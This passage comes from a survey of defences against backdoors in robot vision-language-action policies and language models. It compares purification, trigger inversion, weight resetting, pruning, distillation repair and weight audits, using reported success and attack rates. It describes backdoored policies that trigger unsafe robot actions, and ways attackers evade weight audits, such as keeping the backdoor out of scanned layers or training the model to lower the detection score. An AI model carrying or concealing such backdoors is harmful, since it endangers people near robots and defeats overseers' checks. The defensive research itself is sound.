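For the attention test, Bera sorts the patches in each layer, from the middle of the network onwards, into six groups by how much attention they receive, and keeps the group with the highest average. Li and colleagues chose six to match the number of joints in the arm, though the number of joints has no obvious connection to how attention divides up an image.

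Bera then fills the gaps with a masked autoencoder, a network that reconstructs hidden parts of images. Li and colleagues hid a random 5% to 25% of each training image and trained the network to restore it from the visible parts and a numerical summary of the whole image. On the robot, the network redraws the erased patches and the policy receives the completed image. The summary comes from the original image, including the trigger, so traces of the trigger could in principle return in the redrawn patches.

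Li and colleagues tested Bera on physical robots using OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a model for hands with fingers. The four tasks were grasping a drinks can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. The trigger was a checkerboard that covered a tenth of the camera's view, and it made the robot do something dangerous, such as hitting a teddy bear or the table. ASR here means the share of triggered trials in which the robot did this. Bera lowered ASR from 90–97% to 3–13% across the eight combinations of model and task, with 30 trials each. Clean success fell by at most one trial in 30.

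The paper also compares Bera with other ways of cleaning images. ZIP blurs the whole picture and redraws it with an image generator. SampDetox adds noise and then removes it with a similar network. DeDe hides patches at random and reconstructs them. The figures are OpenVLA's averages over the four tasks.

| Defence | Clean success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| ZIP | 65.8% | 63.3% |
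| SampDetox | 74.2% | 76.7% |
| DeDe | 76.7% | 49.2% |
| Bera | 80.0% | 5.0% |

Methods that redraw the whole image hurt performance on the ordinary task and still leave most of the attack intact. DeDe does somewhat better because hiding patches at random sometimes hides the trigger. Bera's advantage comes mostly from choosing the right patches, but its developers ran the comparison, and the results are averages of small samples.

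A robot can still fail at its task when a defense blocks the attacker's action. In Li and colleagues' tests on DexGraspVLA with Bera running, the robot performed the correct action in an average of 74.2% of triggered trials, ranging from 66.7% for the tissue to 83.3% for the can. It performed the attacker's action in 8.3% and neither action in about 17.5%. Much of that 17.5% is ordinary failure, because the same policy failed 14.2% of clean trials with Bera running. With DeDe, the robot performed the correct action in only 34.2% of triggered trials.

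When Li and colleagues set the flagged patches to zero instead of redrawing them, the combined score for clean success and blocked attacks fell from 87.5 to 68.3. The policy never saw images with blank patches in training.

That result makes it uncertain whether a simpler method for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, would work on robots. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) introduces CleanSight, which finds image patches that draw attention away from the words of the question and deletes them without redrawing anything. It outperformed methods that clean pixels. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which proposes a rival defence that edits the model's weights, later reported that CleanSight still left an ASR of 11.7% on one attack and that a similar method,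 PurMM, left 50.0%. Missing patches may also affect a robot arm more than a chatbot, because the arm has to judge positions precisely.

### TrustVLA: covering regions to see which one matters

TrustVLA changes the image only after its detector, which tracks abnormal uncertainty inside the model, raises an alarm. It then finds the trigger by trial and error.

The method ranks image patches by how much more attention they receive in the late layers than across the whole network, and normally keeps the top eight. It builds small candidate regions around them, each limited to 16 of the 256 patches, or about 6% of the image. It covers one region at a time, runs the image through the model again and recalculates the detector's score:

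Δ(S) = R(X) − R(M(X, S))

R is the score, X is the original observation and M(X, S) is the same observation with region S covered. A large Δ means that region S caused much of the abnormal score. Covering the bowl that the robot is reaching for should have little effect on the score, even if the model attends most to the bowl.

TrustVLA ranks regions by how much covering them lowers the score, balanced against how small they are. It accepts a region only if covering it brings the score back below the alarm threshold, and it can merge neighbouring regions that have similar effects. It then fills in the accepted region from the surrounding image (inpainting), and the policy acts on the result. If no region passes, the system reports a failure and the robot should stop.

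Fu and colleagues also give a condition under which this restores the original movement:

‖a_cleaned − a_clean‖ ≤ L × η

The left side is the difference between the policy's movement after cleaning and the movement it would have made without the trigger. η is the largest remaining difference in the image features, and L limits how much a change in features can change the movement. The formula doesn't guarantee that η is small, because that depends on finding the right region and filling it in well. It also doesn't fully cover OpenVLA, which chooses each number in the movement from 256 bins, so a tiny change can push the choice into the next bin.

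The table shows results on OpenVLA, with 500 clean and 500 triggered rollouts per suite. The last column is the share of clean success that the trigger still removes with the defence running.

| Attack | Suite | Clean success | Triggered success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 98.2% | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| BadVLA | LIBERO-Object | 99.0% | 90.6% | 8.5% |
| BadVLA | LIBERO-Goal | 97.8% | 88.6% | 9.4% |
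| BadVLA | LIBERO-10 | 92.8% | 84.0% | 9.5% |
| INFUSE | LIBERO-Spatial | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| INFUSE | LIBERO-Object | 98.0% | 97.4% | 0.6% |
| INFUSE | LIBERO-Goal | 95.0% | 93.4% | 1.7% |
| INFUSE | LIBERO-10 | 92.4% | 86.6% | 6.3% |

TrustVLA reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE. The success rate on clean tasks stayed within about one percentage point of the undefended policies' rate. ASR stayed at or below about 9% when the BadVLA trigger's appearance, size or position changed. TrustVLA also limited ASR to 6.3% or less on two models that Fu and colleagues had trained to imitate normal internal signs, though each model was tested on only 50 triggered rollouts.

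When Fu and colleagues gave the inpainting step the true location of the BadVLA trigger, average success with the trigger present rose from 90.2% to 96.1%, almost as high as clean success. Most of the remaining loss therefore comes from locating the trigger imprecisely, along with a few missed detections on LIBERO-Goal, and very little comes from the inpainting itself. In a check of 50 triggered rollouts on the long tasks, the detector caught the trigger in all 50, but the robot still failed in five. All five failures were in two tasks with crowded scenes, where painting over a trigger can easily cover something the robot needs. One task was putting a mug and a pudding beside a plate, and the other was putting a book into a narrow compartment.

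The search is sensitive to its settings. The INFUSE policy succeeded in 73.6% of triggered rollouts on LIBERO-Goal with an earlier configuration and 93.4% with the final one, which merges neighbouring regions. The detector caught every trigger in both cases. In a separate BadVLA test, the full merging rule raised success on the long tasks from 57.0% to 83.5% but lowered it on LIBERO-Goal from 86.5% to 74.0%. A user without triggered examples could not tell which settings suit their robot.

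Judging by the paper's timing figures, each search also takes about 0.4 seconds, roughly four times as long as OpenVLA needs to choose an action. The search ran on only 3% to 8% of policy calls in triggered rollouts, so the system probably searches about once per rollout and then reuses the region. That delay is acceptable for an arm moving a bowl across a table, but a robot handling something dangerous would have to pause while the search runs.

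### A low ASR from a damaged baseline

TrustVLA was less effective on π0.5. On the ten long tasks, it raised triggered success from zero to 60.6%. The ASR was 24.1%, measured against the backdoored policy's own clean success, which was well below a sound policy's. Fu and colleagues describe these runs as a check that the method can transfer to another model, since they didn't tune it for π0.5.

They also tested the method on the physical arm, in the berry and block-stacking tasks. The table shows successes out of 30 and the loss against two baselines.

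| | Berries in a bowl | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sound policy, clean | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored policy, clean | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoored policy, triggered | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoored policy with TrustVLA, triggered | 15 | 24 |
| Loss against the backdoored policy's clean rate | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| Loss against the sound policy's clean rate | 42.3% | 20.0% |

Fu and colleagues report the first of the two losses as the ASR. For the berries, it is (17 − 15)/17, or 11.8%, which looks like an almost complete recovery even though the robot failed half the time. The baseline is low because the backdoored policy was much worse than the sound one even without a trigger. The ASR also makes the berry task look safer than the block task, where the robot succeeded in 24 of 30 trials.

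The reported figure is useful for judging whether inpainting removes the trigger's effect. Fifteen successes and 17 are statistically indistinguishable, so the inpainting removed most or all of that effect. But cleaning the image can't restore the skill the policy lost when the attacker trained it. The owner wants berries in the bowl, so the comparison with a sound policy is more relevant to them.

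### Triggers that cannot be cut out

Bera and TrustVLA both assume that the trigger is small, visible and separate from everything the robot needs for the task. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had earlier made a similar assumption explicit in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, where they proposed cleaning a suspect policy's observations and proved a guarantee for the result.

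Their method collects observations from an environment without triggers and finds the directions in which they vary most. These directions define a "safe subspace". During use, the method projects each new observation onto it:

s′ = U Uᵀ s

Here s is the observation as a list of numbers, and the columns of U are the main directions of the clean data. The projection removes any part of s outside the space these directions span, so a trigger that lies entirely outside that space never reaches the policy.

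*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the method to learned controllers for mobile-phone networks, writes the guarantee as a limit on how much performance the cleaned policy can lose under attack, compared with the best clean policy:

loss ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_d₊₁ + … + λ_D) + estimation error

Each λ measures how much clean observations vary in one direction, and the sum covers the directions that the projection discards. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and L again limits how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its input. Keeping more directions therefore makes the first term smaller, but it also leaves more directions in which a trigger can pass through the projection.

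The proof by Bharti and colleagues requires a number of clean interactions proportional to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), where D is the length of the observation and ε is the permitted loss. For the video game Breakout, D is about 28,000, so with a typical γ of 0.99 and ε = 1, and ignoring the constant factor, the proof requires almost three trillion interactions. In practice, the method worked on two Atari games with far fewer, and *ORAN-DEFEND* reports full recovery on one controller after only eight clean episodes.

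Vyas and colleagues showed that the projection can fail when the trigger lies inside the safe subspace. In Breakout, it removed a small white square in a corner of the screen where nothing normally appears, but it didn't remove a trigger that looked like a missing tile in the wall. With that trigger, the policy's score stayed low no matter how many directions they kept. Tiles disappear during normal play, so the projection has to preserve that kind of change for the agent to play at all. The cleaning procedure also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

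Bera has the same weakness in a milder form. Li and colleagues tested a checkerboard, a circular block and a red bottle cap as triggers on the can-grasping task. The bottle cap belongs in a scene with drinks, and more attacks succeeded with it than with the other two. A trigger that is part of the task is harder still to handle. If a red mug is the trigger and the user asks for the red mug, painting it out prevents the attack but also makes the task impossible. Fu and colleagues intend TrustVLA to stop the robot in such cases, and when the trigger is a colour filter over the whole image.

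TrustVLA also can't clean anything that its detector misses, and in *TMT*'s tests on new tasks the detector missed most triggered GoBA rollouts and almost all DropVLA ones. Painting over GoBA's box would probably work well, since the box has nothing to do with the user's task, but the search would rarely start. The detector's frequent false alarms on the GoBA model would each make TrustVLA either stop unnecessarily or paint over part of a harmless scene, perhaps including the object the robot was supposed to pick up.

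Cleaning the image does nothing against a trigger phrase, and the text defences in *AttackVLA* weren't a usable alternative. A trigger that needs both an object and a phrase might be easier to stop, because removing either one could be enough, but only if the policy ignores each one when it appears alone.

A pose trigger, like the one in State Backdoor, reaches the policy through its joint readings. Bera and TrustVLA were tested only against triggers in the camera image. Moving the arm to the same home position before every task is a simple precaution that keeps a pose-triggered backdoor dormant in ordinary use. It wouldn't help if the home position were the trigger, or if someone had miscalibrated the joints so that the readings were wrong in every position.

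## Inspecting and repairing the model itself

Cleaning the inputs leaves the backdoor in the policy, so any trigger that the detector misses still works. A user who has the weights could instead try to find the trigger before the robot moves, or change the weights so that the trigger stops working.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for an input that switches a backdoor on. For an image classifier, the defender takes some clean images, picks a class c and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put every image in that class:

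minimise over m and p: average of loss(f((1 − m) × x + m × p), c) + λ × size of m

Here f is the classifier, x is a clean image, p is a pattern, the mask m sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and λ sets the penalty for large masks. The search adjusts m and p in small steps, much as training adjusts weights. Making a classifier without a backdoor read every street sign as a speed limit takes a large patch. If a backdoor lets a sticker do this, the search should find a patch about the size of a sticker. The defender repeats the search for every class and suspects any class with an unusually small patch.

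Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that inversion methods need to know the attacker's target output or try every possible one. A classifier that recognizes a few dozen street signs requires only a few dozen searches, but OpenVLA can choose among 256⁷ (about 72 quadrillion) movements at every step. The target output can also change from one moment to the next while the trigger is present, as *TMT* notes. With GoBA, the attack that makes the robot fetch a box, the movement depends on where the arm and the box are.

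DropVLA should be an easier case because its target is always an open gripper. BadVLA is harder because it has no target. A defender could look for the patch that disturbs the policy's movements most, but policies without backdoors are vulnerable to such patches too, so finding one isn't evidence of a backdoor.

Language models pose a similar problem because they can write almost anything. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a public competition in which the best gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as randomly sampled sentences did. A later method detected 36 of 41 backdoored language models with no false positives, partly by searching for text that captures the model's attention. A similar search might help with robot policies, where triggers also draw attention, but it would still have to rule out ordinary objects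 that the policy needs to look at.

Li and colleagues tested two inversion methods alongside Bera, the defence that erases suspicious image patches. UNICORN uses one search objective for many kinds of trigger. BTI-DBF(P) narrows the search by first separating out the features behind the model's normal answers, then uses what the search finds to neutralise the backdoor. The table gives averages over the four physical tasks, with 30 trials each. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials in which the robot did the attacker's unsafe action.

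| Defence | OpenVLA, clean success | OpenVLA, ASR | DexGraspVLA, clean success | DexGraspVLA, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 93.3% | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| UNICORN | 72.5% | 75.0% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| BTI-DBF(P) | 75.0% | 61.7% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With UNICORN, ASR on individual OpenVLA tasks still ranged from 46.7% to 93.3%. The defense was least effective on grasping a can, where it prevented one unsafe action in 30 trials, and most effective on pulling out a tissue, where it halved the ASR but reduced clean successes from 22 to 19.

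Preventing the unsafe action also rarely restored the correct one. On DexGraspVLA, the robot did the correct action in only 8.3% of triggered trials with UNICORN and 18.3% with BTI-DBF(P). These backdoors were probably easier targets for inversion than most robot backdoors, because the attacker had trained the policy towards specific unsafe actions. But Li and colleagues don't explain what output the searches aimed for, so the results may partly reflect how they adapted the two methods.

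### Resetting and pruning weights

A defender who has a clean earlier version of the model can reset the parts that have changed most since then. Fu and colleagues compared this method, which they call ΔW Auditing, with TrustVLA. They ranked modules by how far their weights had moved from the clean version and reset the top 20%. They measured attack success rate (ASR) as the share of clean success that the trigger takes away.

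| Attack | Suite | Clean success after reset | Triggered success after reset | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 98.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| BadVLA | LIBERO-Object | 97.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| BadVLA | LIBERO-Goal | 99.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| BadVLA | LIBERO-10 | 90.4% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| INFUSE | LIBERO-Spatial | 97.6% | 77.2% | 20.9% |
| INFUSE | LIBERO-Object | 98.0% | 61.4% | 37.3% |
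| INFUSE | LIBERO-Goal | 92.6% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| INFUSE | LIBERO-10 | 89.2% | 15.0% | 83.2% |

The reset left BadVLA's average ASR at 99.9%, probably because it missed the projector, which stage I of the attack modifies. If the reset had restored the original projector, triggered images would have produced nearly the same features as clean ones, and the robot should mostly have succeeded. Stage II trains the rest of the model, which is much larger, so the projector may not have ranked among the most changed parts. Fu and colleagues likewise caution that the size of a weight change can correlate with an attack without showing where the trigger acts.

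For INFUSE, the reset lowered average ASR to 60.1%, but it removed most of the backdoor on LIBERO-Spatial and almost none of it on LIBERO-Goal. Clean success stayed above 92% in both cases, so a user couldn't tell them apart. Resetting more modules might remove more of the backdoor, though it would also remove more of what the policy learned about its tasks.

Fine-pruning doesn't need a clean version of the model. A backdoor may occupy units that ordinary tasks hardly use, so the defender runs the model on clean inputs, removes the least active units, and trains what remains on clean data. In Fu and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning ruined the policy. The one complete pair of runs, with INFUSE on LIBERO-Spatial, had no successes in 500 clean rollouts and none in 500 triggered ones. Clean success was also 1.2% or lower in partial runs on LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10, and in a partial run of a stand-in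 procedure on BadVLA.

On LIBERO-Object, the pruned policy succeeded in 77 of 179 clean rollouts and none of 149 triggered ones, so pruning cut clean-task success by more than half and left the trigger fully effective. Fu and colleagues left fine-pruning out of their main comparison because attack success rate means little for a policy that fails even without the trigger. The tests don't compare different amounts of pruning, so lighter pruning might do less damage.

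Pruning may also harm robot policies more than classifiers. An extra 1% of errors lowers a classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point, but if pruning gives a robot a 1% chance of making a movement that ruins the task at each step, only about 5% of 300-step rollouts will avoid one.

Quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, could also disturb a backdoor that depends on exact values. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on vision-language models that AI agents had backdoored by editing the weights directly. One backdoor in a content-moderation model worked every time at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision. Another, in a model that reads text in documents, still worked 96% of the time at 4-bit precision, though not at 8-bit. In most of the remaining cases, quantization disabled the backdoor but also damaged the model's clean answers. The best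 result came from a second moderation model at 4-bit precision, where the backdoor stopped working and 98% of clean ratings still matched the original model's. At 8-bit precision, however, the same model gave malformed answers to nearly every clean input, so an owner can't count on getting the better result.

### Teaching the policy to ignore the trigger

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data does not train the policy to act correctly when the trigger is present. *TMT*, which mainly proposes a run-time detector, also describes a repair that trains this behavior. The repair needs no separate clean policy, because the backdoored policy already does the task well in clean scenes and can serve as the teacher.

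The defender makes two copies of the policy, freezes one as the teacher T and trains the other as the student S. At each step, the teacher chooses a movement from a clean view of the scene. The simulator carries out that movement in two versions of the scene, one with the trigger and one without. This keeps the robot in the same position in both, so the two camera images differ mainly in the trigger. The training loss is:

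L = average of ‖S(o, l) − T(o, l)‖² + ‖S(o′, l) − T(o, l)‖²

Here o is the clean observation, o′ is the matching observation with the trigger, and l is the instruction. The first term keeps the student's clean behaviour close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to make the same movement when the trigger is in view.

*TMT* reports these success rates on the ten long LIBERO tasks:

| Backdoor | Clean, before | Triggered, before | Clean, after | Triggered, after |
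|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

The repaired policies did about as well with the trigger as without it, and clean success fell by at most 2.2 points. The same training was effective against all three backdoors, even though they work quite differently. The evaluation covers only one suite, and *TMT* calls it preliminary.

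However, the defender needs to know the trigger to produce o′. *TMT*'s detector is designed for a defender who has neither the trigger nor any triggered examples, but the paper doesn't discuss how that defender would obtain the pairs for the repair. The operator could use an alarm to work out which object was the trigger, then train the student with that object. If the trigger is a mug, removing it is the quickest fix, but retraining also protects the robot if someone brings another mug.

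The repair would probably leave a second, undiscovered trigger in place, because the loss includes only scenes with the known trigger. A defender might avoid this by training on pairs with hundreds of unrelated objects, so that the policy learns to ignore anything irrelevant to the task. *TMT* didn't test this, and it would work only if the attacker's object resembled one of those used in training.

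Collecting the pairs is also harder outside a simulator, because a physical arm would have to repeat the same movements in two matched scenes, or someone would have to add the trigger to recorded images digitally. The student also copies the teacher's faults. On Fu and colleagues' physical arm, the backdoored policy was much worse at the berry task than a policy without a backdoor, even when the trigger was absent, and a student trained to copy it would keep most of that loss.

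### Reading a trigger word from the weights

Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the weights of a language model without running the suspect model at all. The auditor needs the suspect's weights, the public base model it came from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base. For each word or word fragment k in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the changed weights respond to it:

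response(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖

ΔW is the difference between one weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference model, and x_k is the internal representation of k at that layer, measured once on the base model. The average covers the matrices that take this representation as input within one attention or feed-forward block. If training taught the model to detect a particular word, these matrices should respond unusually strongly to it.

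The raw responses are nearly useless, because all fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to amplify the same words. Two unrelated clean versions had responses that correlated at 0.78. The method therefore compares each word with its own normal range:

z = (response(k) − μ_k) / s_k

μ_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of the responses for that word among the clean versions. The method takes each word's highest z over the early layers and reports the word with the largest value. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 entries.

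Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on new triggers. The procedure identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. An auditor can also use the same score to detect whether a model has a backdoor, by setting a threshold from clean models. This test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, because the threshold came from models trained differently. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false positives without missing any backdoors.

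Attackers who anticipate the method can defeat it. It recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the method scans and disguised those layers. It also failed on all eight models that an attacker had trained to lower the score, and their backdoors still worked every time. In each of those eight models, the trigger ranked first in at least one layer, so a list of about ten candidates would have included it. Khilar didn't measure how many false positives such a list would produce.

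Finding the trigger word also doesn't locate the backdoor in the model's weights. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. A defender could therefore use a method like this to decide which word to investigate, but not which weights to reset.

### Reading the hidden behaviour

Petrowitsch and colleagues mostly tried to identify what the backdoor makes the model do. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model into five backdoored versions, plus variants designed to avoid detection, and compared each one with its base model. One backdoor made the model bring up whales, so a good method should return "whale" near the top of its list.

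Their best method takes the matrices each layer uses to write its results and finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed them. For each direction, it then estimates which words the change would make more likely in the model's output and lists them. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten in at least one list. This score is meant for comparing methods, and calculating it requires knowing the word in advance. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to notice one like "whale" among many lists of unrelated words.

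Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one case, they had searched for the trigger instead of the behaviour, and their method ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoors. It ranked the trigger equally high in the controls, where the phrase had no effect. The method shows which words the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, so an auditor still has to check whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour. To avoid a similar confusion, Khilar also trained each backdoored model on decoy phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording but came with normal answers.

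Every method failed against at least one way of hiding the backdoor. Comparing the models' outputs or internal activations on ordinary text missed the backdoor when the attacker trained the model to leave no trace there. The weight comparison still worked in that case, but it failed when the attacker changed only weights it didn't cover, or rearranged the model's internal units in a way that left its answers unchanged.

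### An AI agent as the auditor

Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights of vision-language models. The agent couldn't run the models and had no sample inputs, triggered images or clean original to compare against. It had to classify each model as edited, unedited or undetermined.

The agent flagged every backdoored model and classified every clean one as unedited. In the backdoored models it found a few layers with unusually large weights next to smooth neighbours. It also found changes in the image-processing weights that routed a signal through otherwise inactive channels, and changes near the output that favoured particular words, such as "Safe". Some clean models had large weights too, and the agent checked whether these were a normal part of the design.

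The paper doesn't say how many models the agent audited, but it describes seven successful backdoors planted in five original models. If the clean set was those five originals, zero false positives is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 45%. The paper reports no failures, but the test covered only backdoors made by directly editing under 0.03% of the weights. Ordinary training changes weights throughout a model, so a backdoor planted through training wouldn't leave the same isolated changes.

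The agent was also looking for signs of editing, which can be legitimate. Dabholkar and colleagues note that others have edited weights directly to improve models' mathematical reasoning, but their own test included no model with harmless edits. Such a model would have served the same purpose as Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls.

### Applying weight audits to robot policies

None of these three audits tested a robot policy. Of the models they did test, the vision-language models are the closest to one, because VLA models like OpenVLA are built from the same basic parts.

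Khilar's method can check every possible trigger word because a language model has a finite vocabulary. It might therefore find a word that triggers a robot, such as "carefully" in some tests of DropVLA. But there is no comparable list of every object that a camera could see.

Looking for the planted behaviour may be more promising for some attacks. OpenVLA represents each movement with entries in the language model's vocabulary, so comparing weights might show that fine-tuning had strengthened the entry for an open gripper. But ordinary training also teaches the robot to open its gripper, so the auditor would need a policy known to be clean, trained on similar tasks, as a control. GoBA would be harder to spot because it has no single characteristic movement, and BadVLA doesn't train the policy to perform a specific behaviour. Many newer models use a separate action head, which has no vocabulary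 entries to inspect.

Model size is another obstacle. Khilar tested only models with up to half a billion parameters, while OpenVLA's language backbone alone has 7 billion. A different weight-based detector, which Khilar cites, separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but its score fell to 0.65 at 7 billion (0.5 is chance).

Some detectors learn from labelled examples instead. Khilar describes one that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned LoRA fine-tunes for each base model. Kim and colleagues needed 10 to 15 GPU-hours for one LoRA fine-tune of OpenVLA, so producing 500 would take 5,000 to 7,500 GPU-hours. Five clean versions for Khilar's own method would take 50 to 75 GPU-hours at the same rate, though Khilar retrained full models, which takes more compute.

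### Model origin and training data

Both language-model audits rely on a clean base model, but INFUSE's attacker publishes a poisoned one for others to fine-tune. The backdoor is then in both the base model and the fine-tuned policy, so it largely cancels out when a user compares them. An auditor would need a version from before the attack, as Fu and colleagues had for their resetting test, and identifying it would require a reliable record of which model came from which.

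Such a record can also catch simpler attacks. Dabholkar and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a backdoored copy of a known model under a nearly identical name, and an insider who alters a model already in use. A cryptographic checksum would expose both if the user gets the correct value from the genuine publisher, because changing even one weight changes the checksum. It offers no protection if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

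Checking the training data could help in that last case. Existing methods look for poisoned examples by how their internal features cluster or by other statistical signatures, but Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that these methods need the poisoned dataset itself. A laboratory that trains on purchased demonstrations has that dataset, while a user who downloads a finished policy usually doesn't. Even in that dataset, the attacker's demonstrations may look ordinary. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues' filter missed every altered demonstration in which the robot put the wrong object in the usual basket, so a check of robot data would also have to compare the robot's actions with its instructions.
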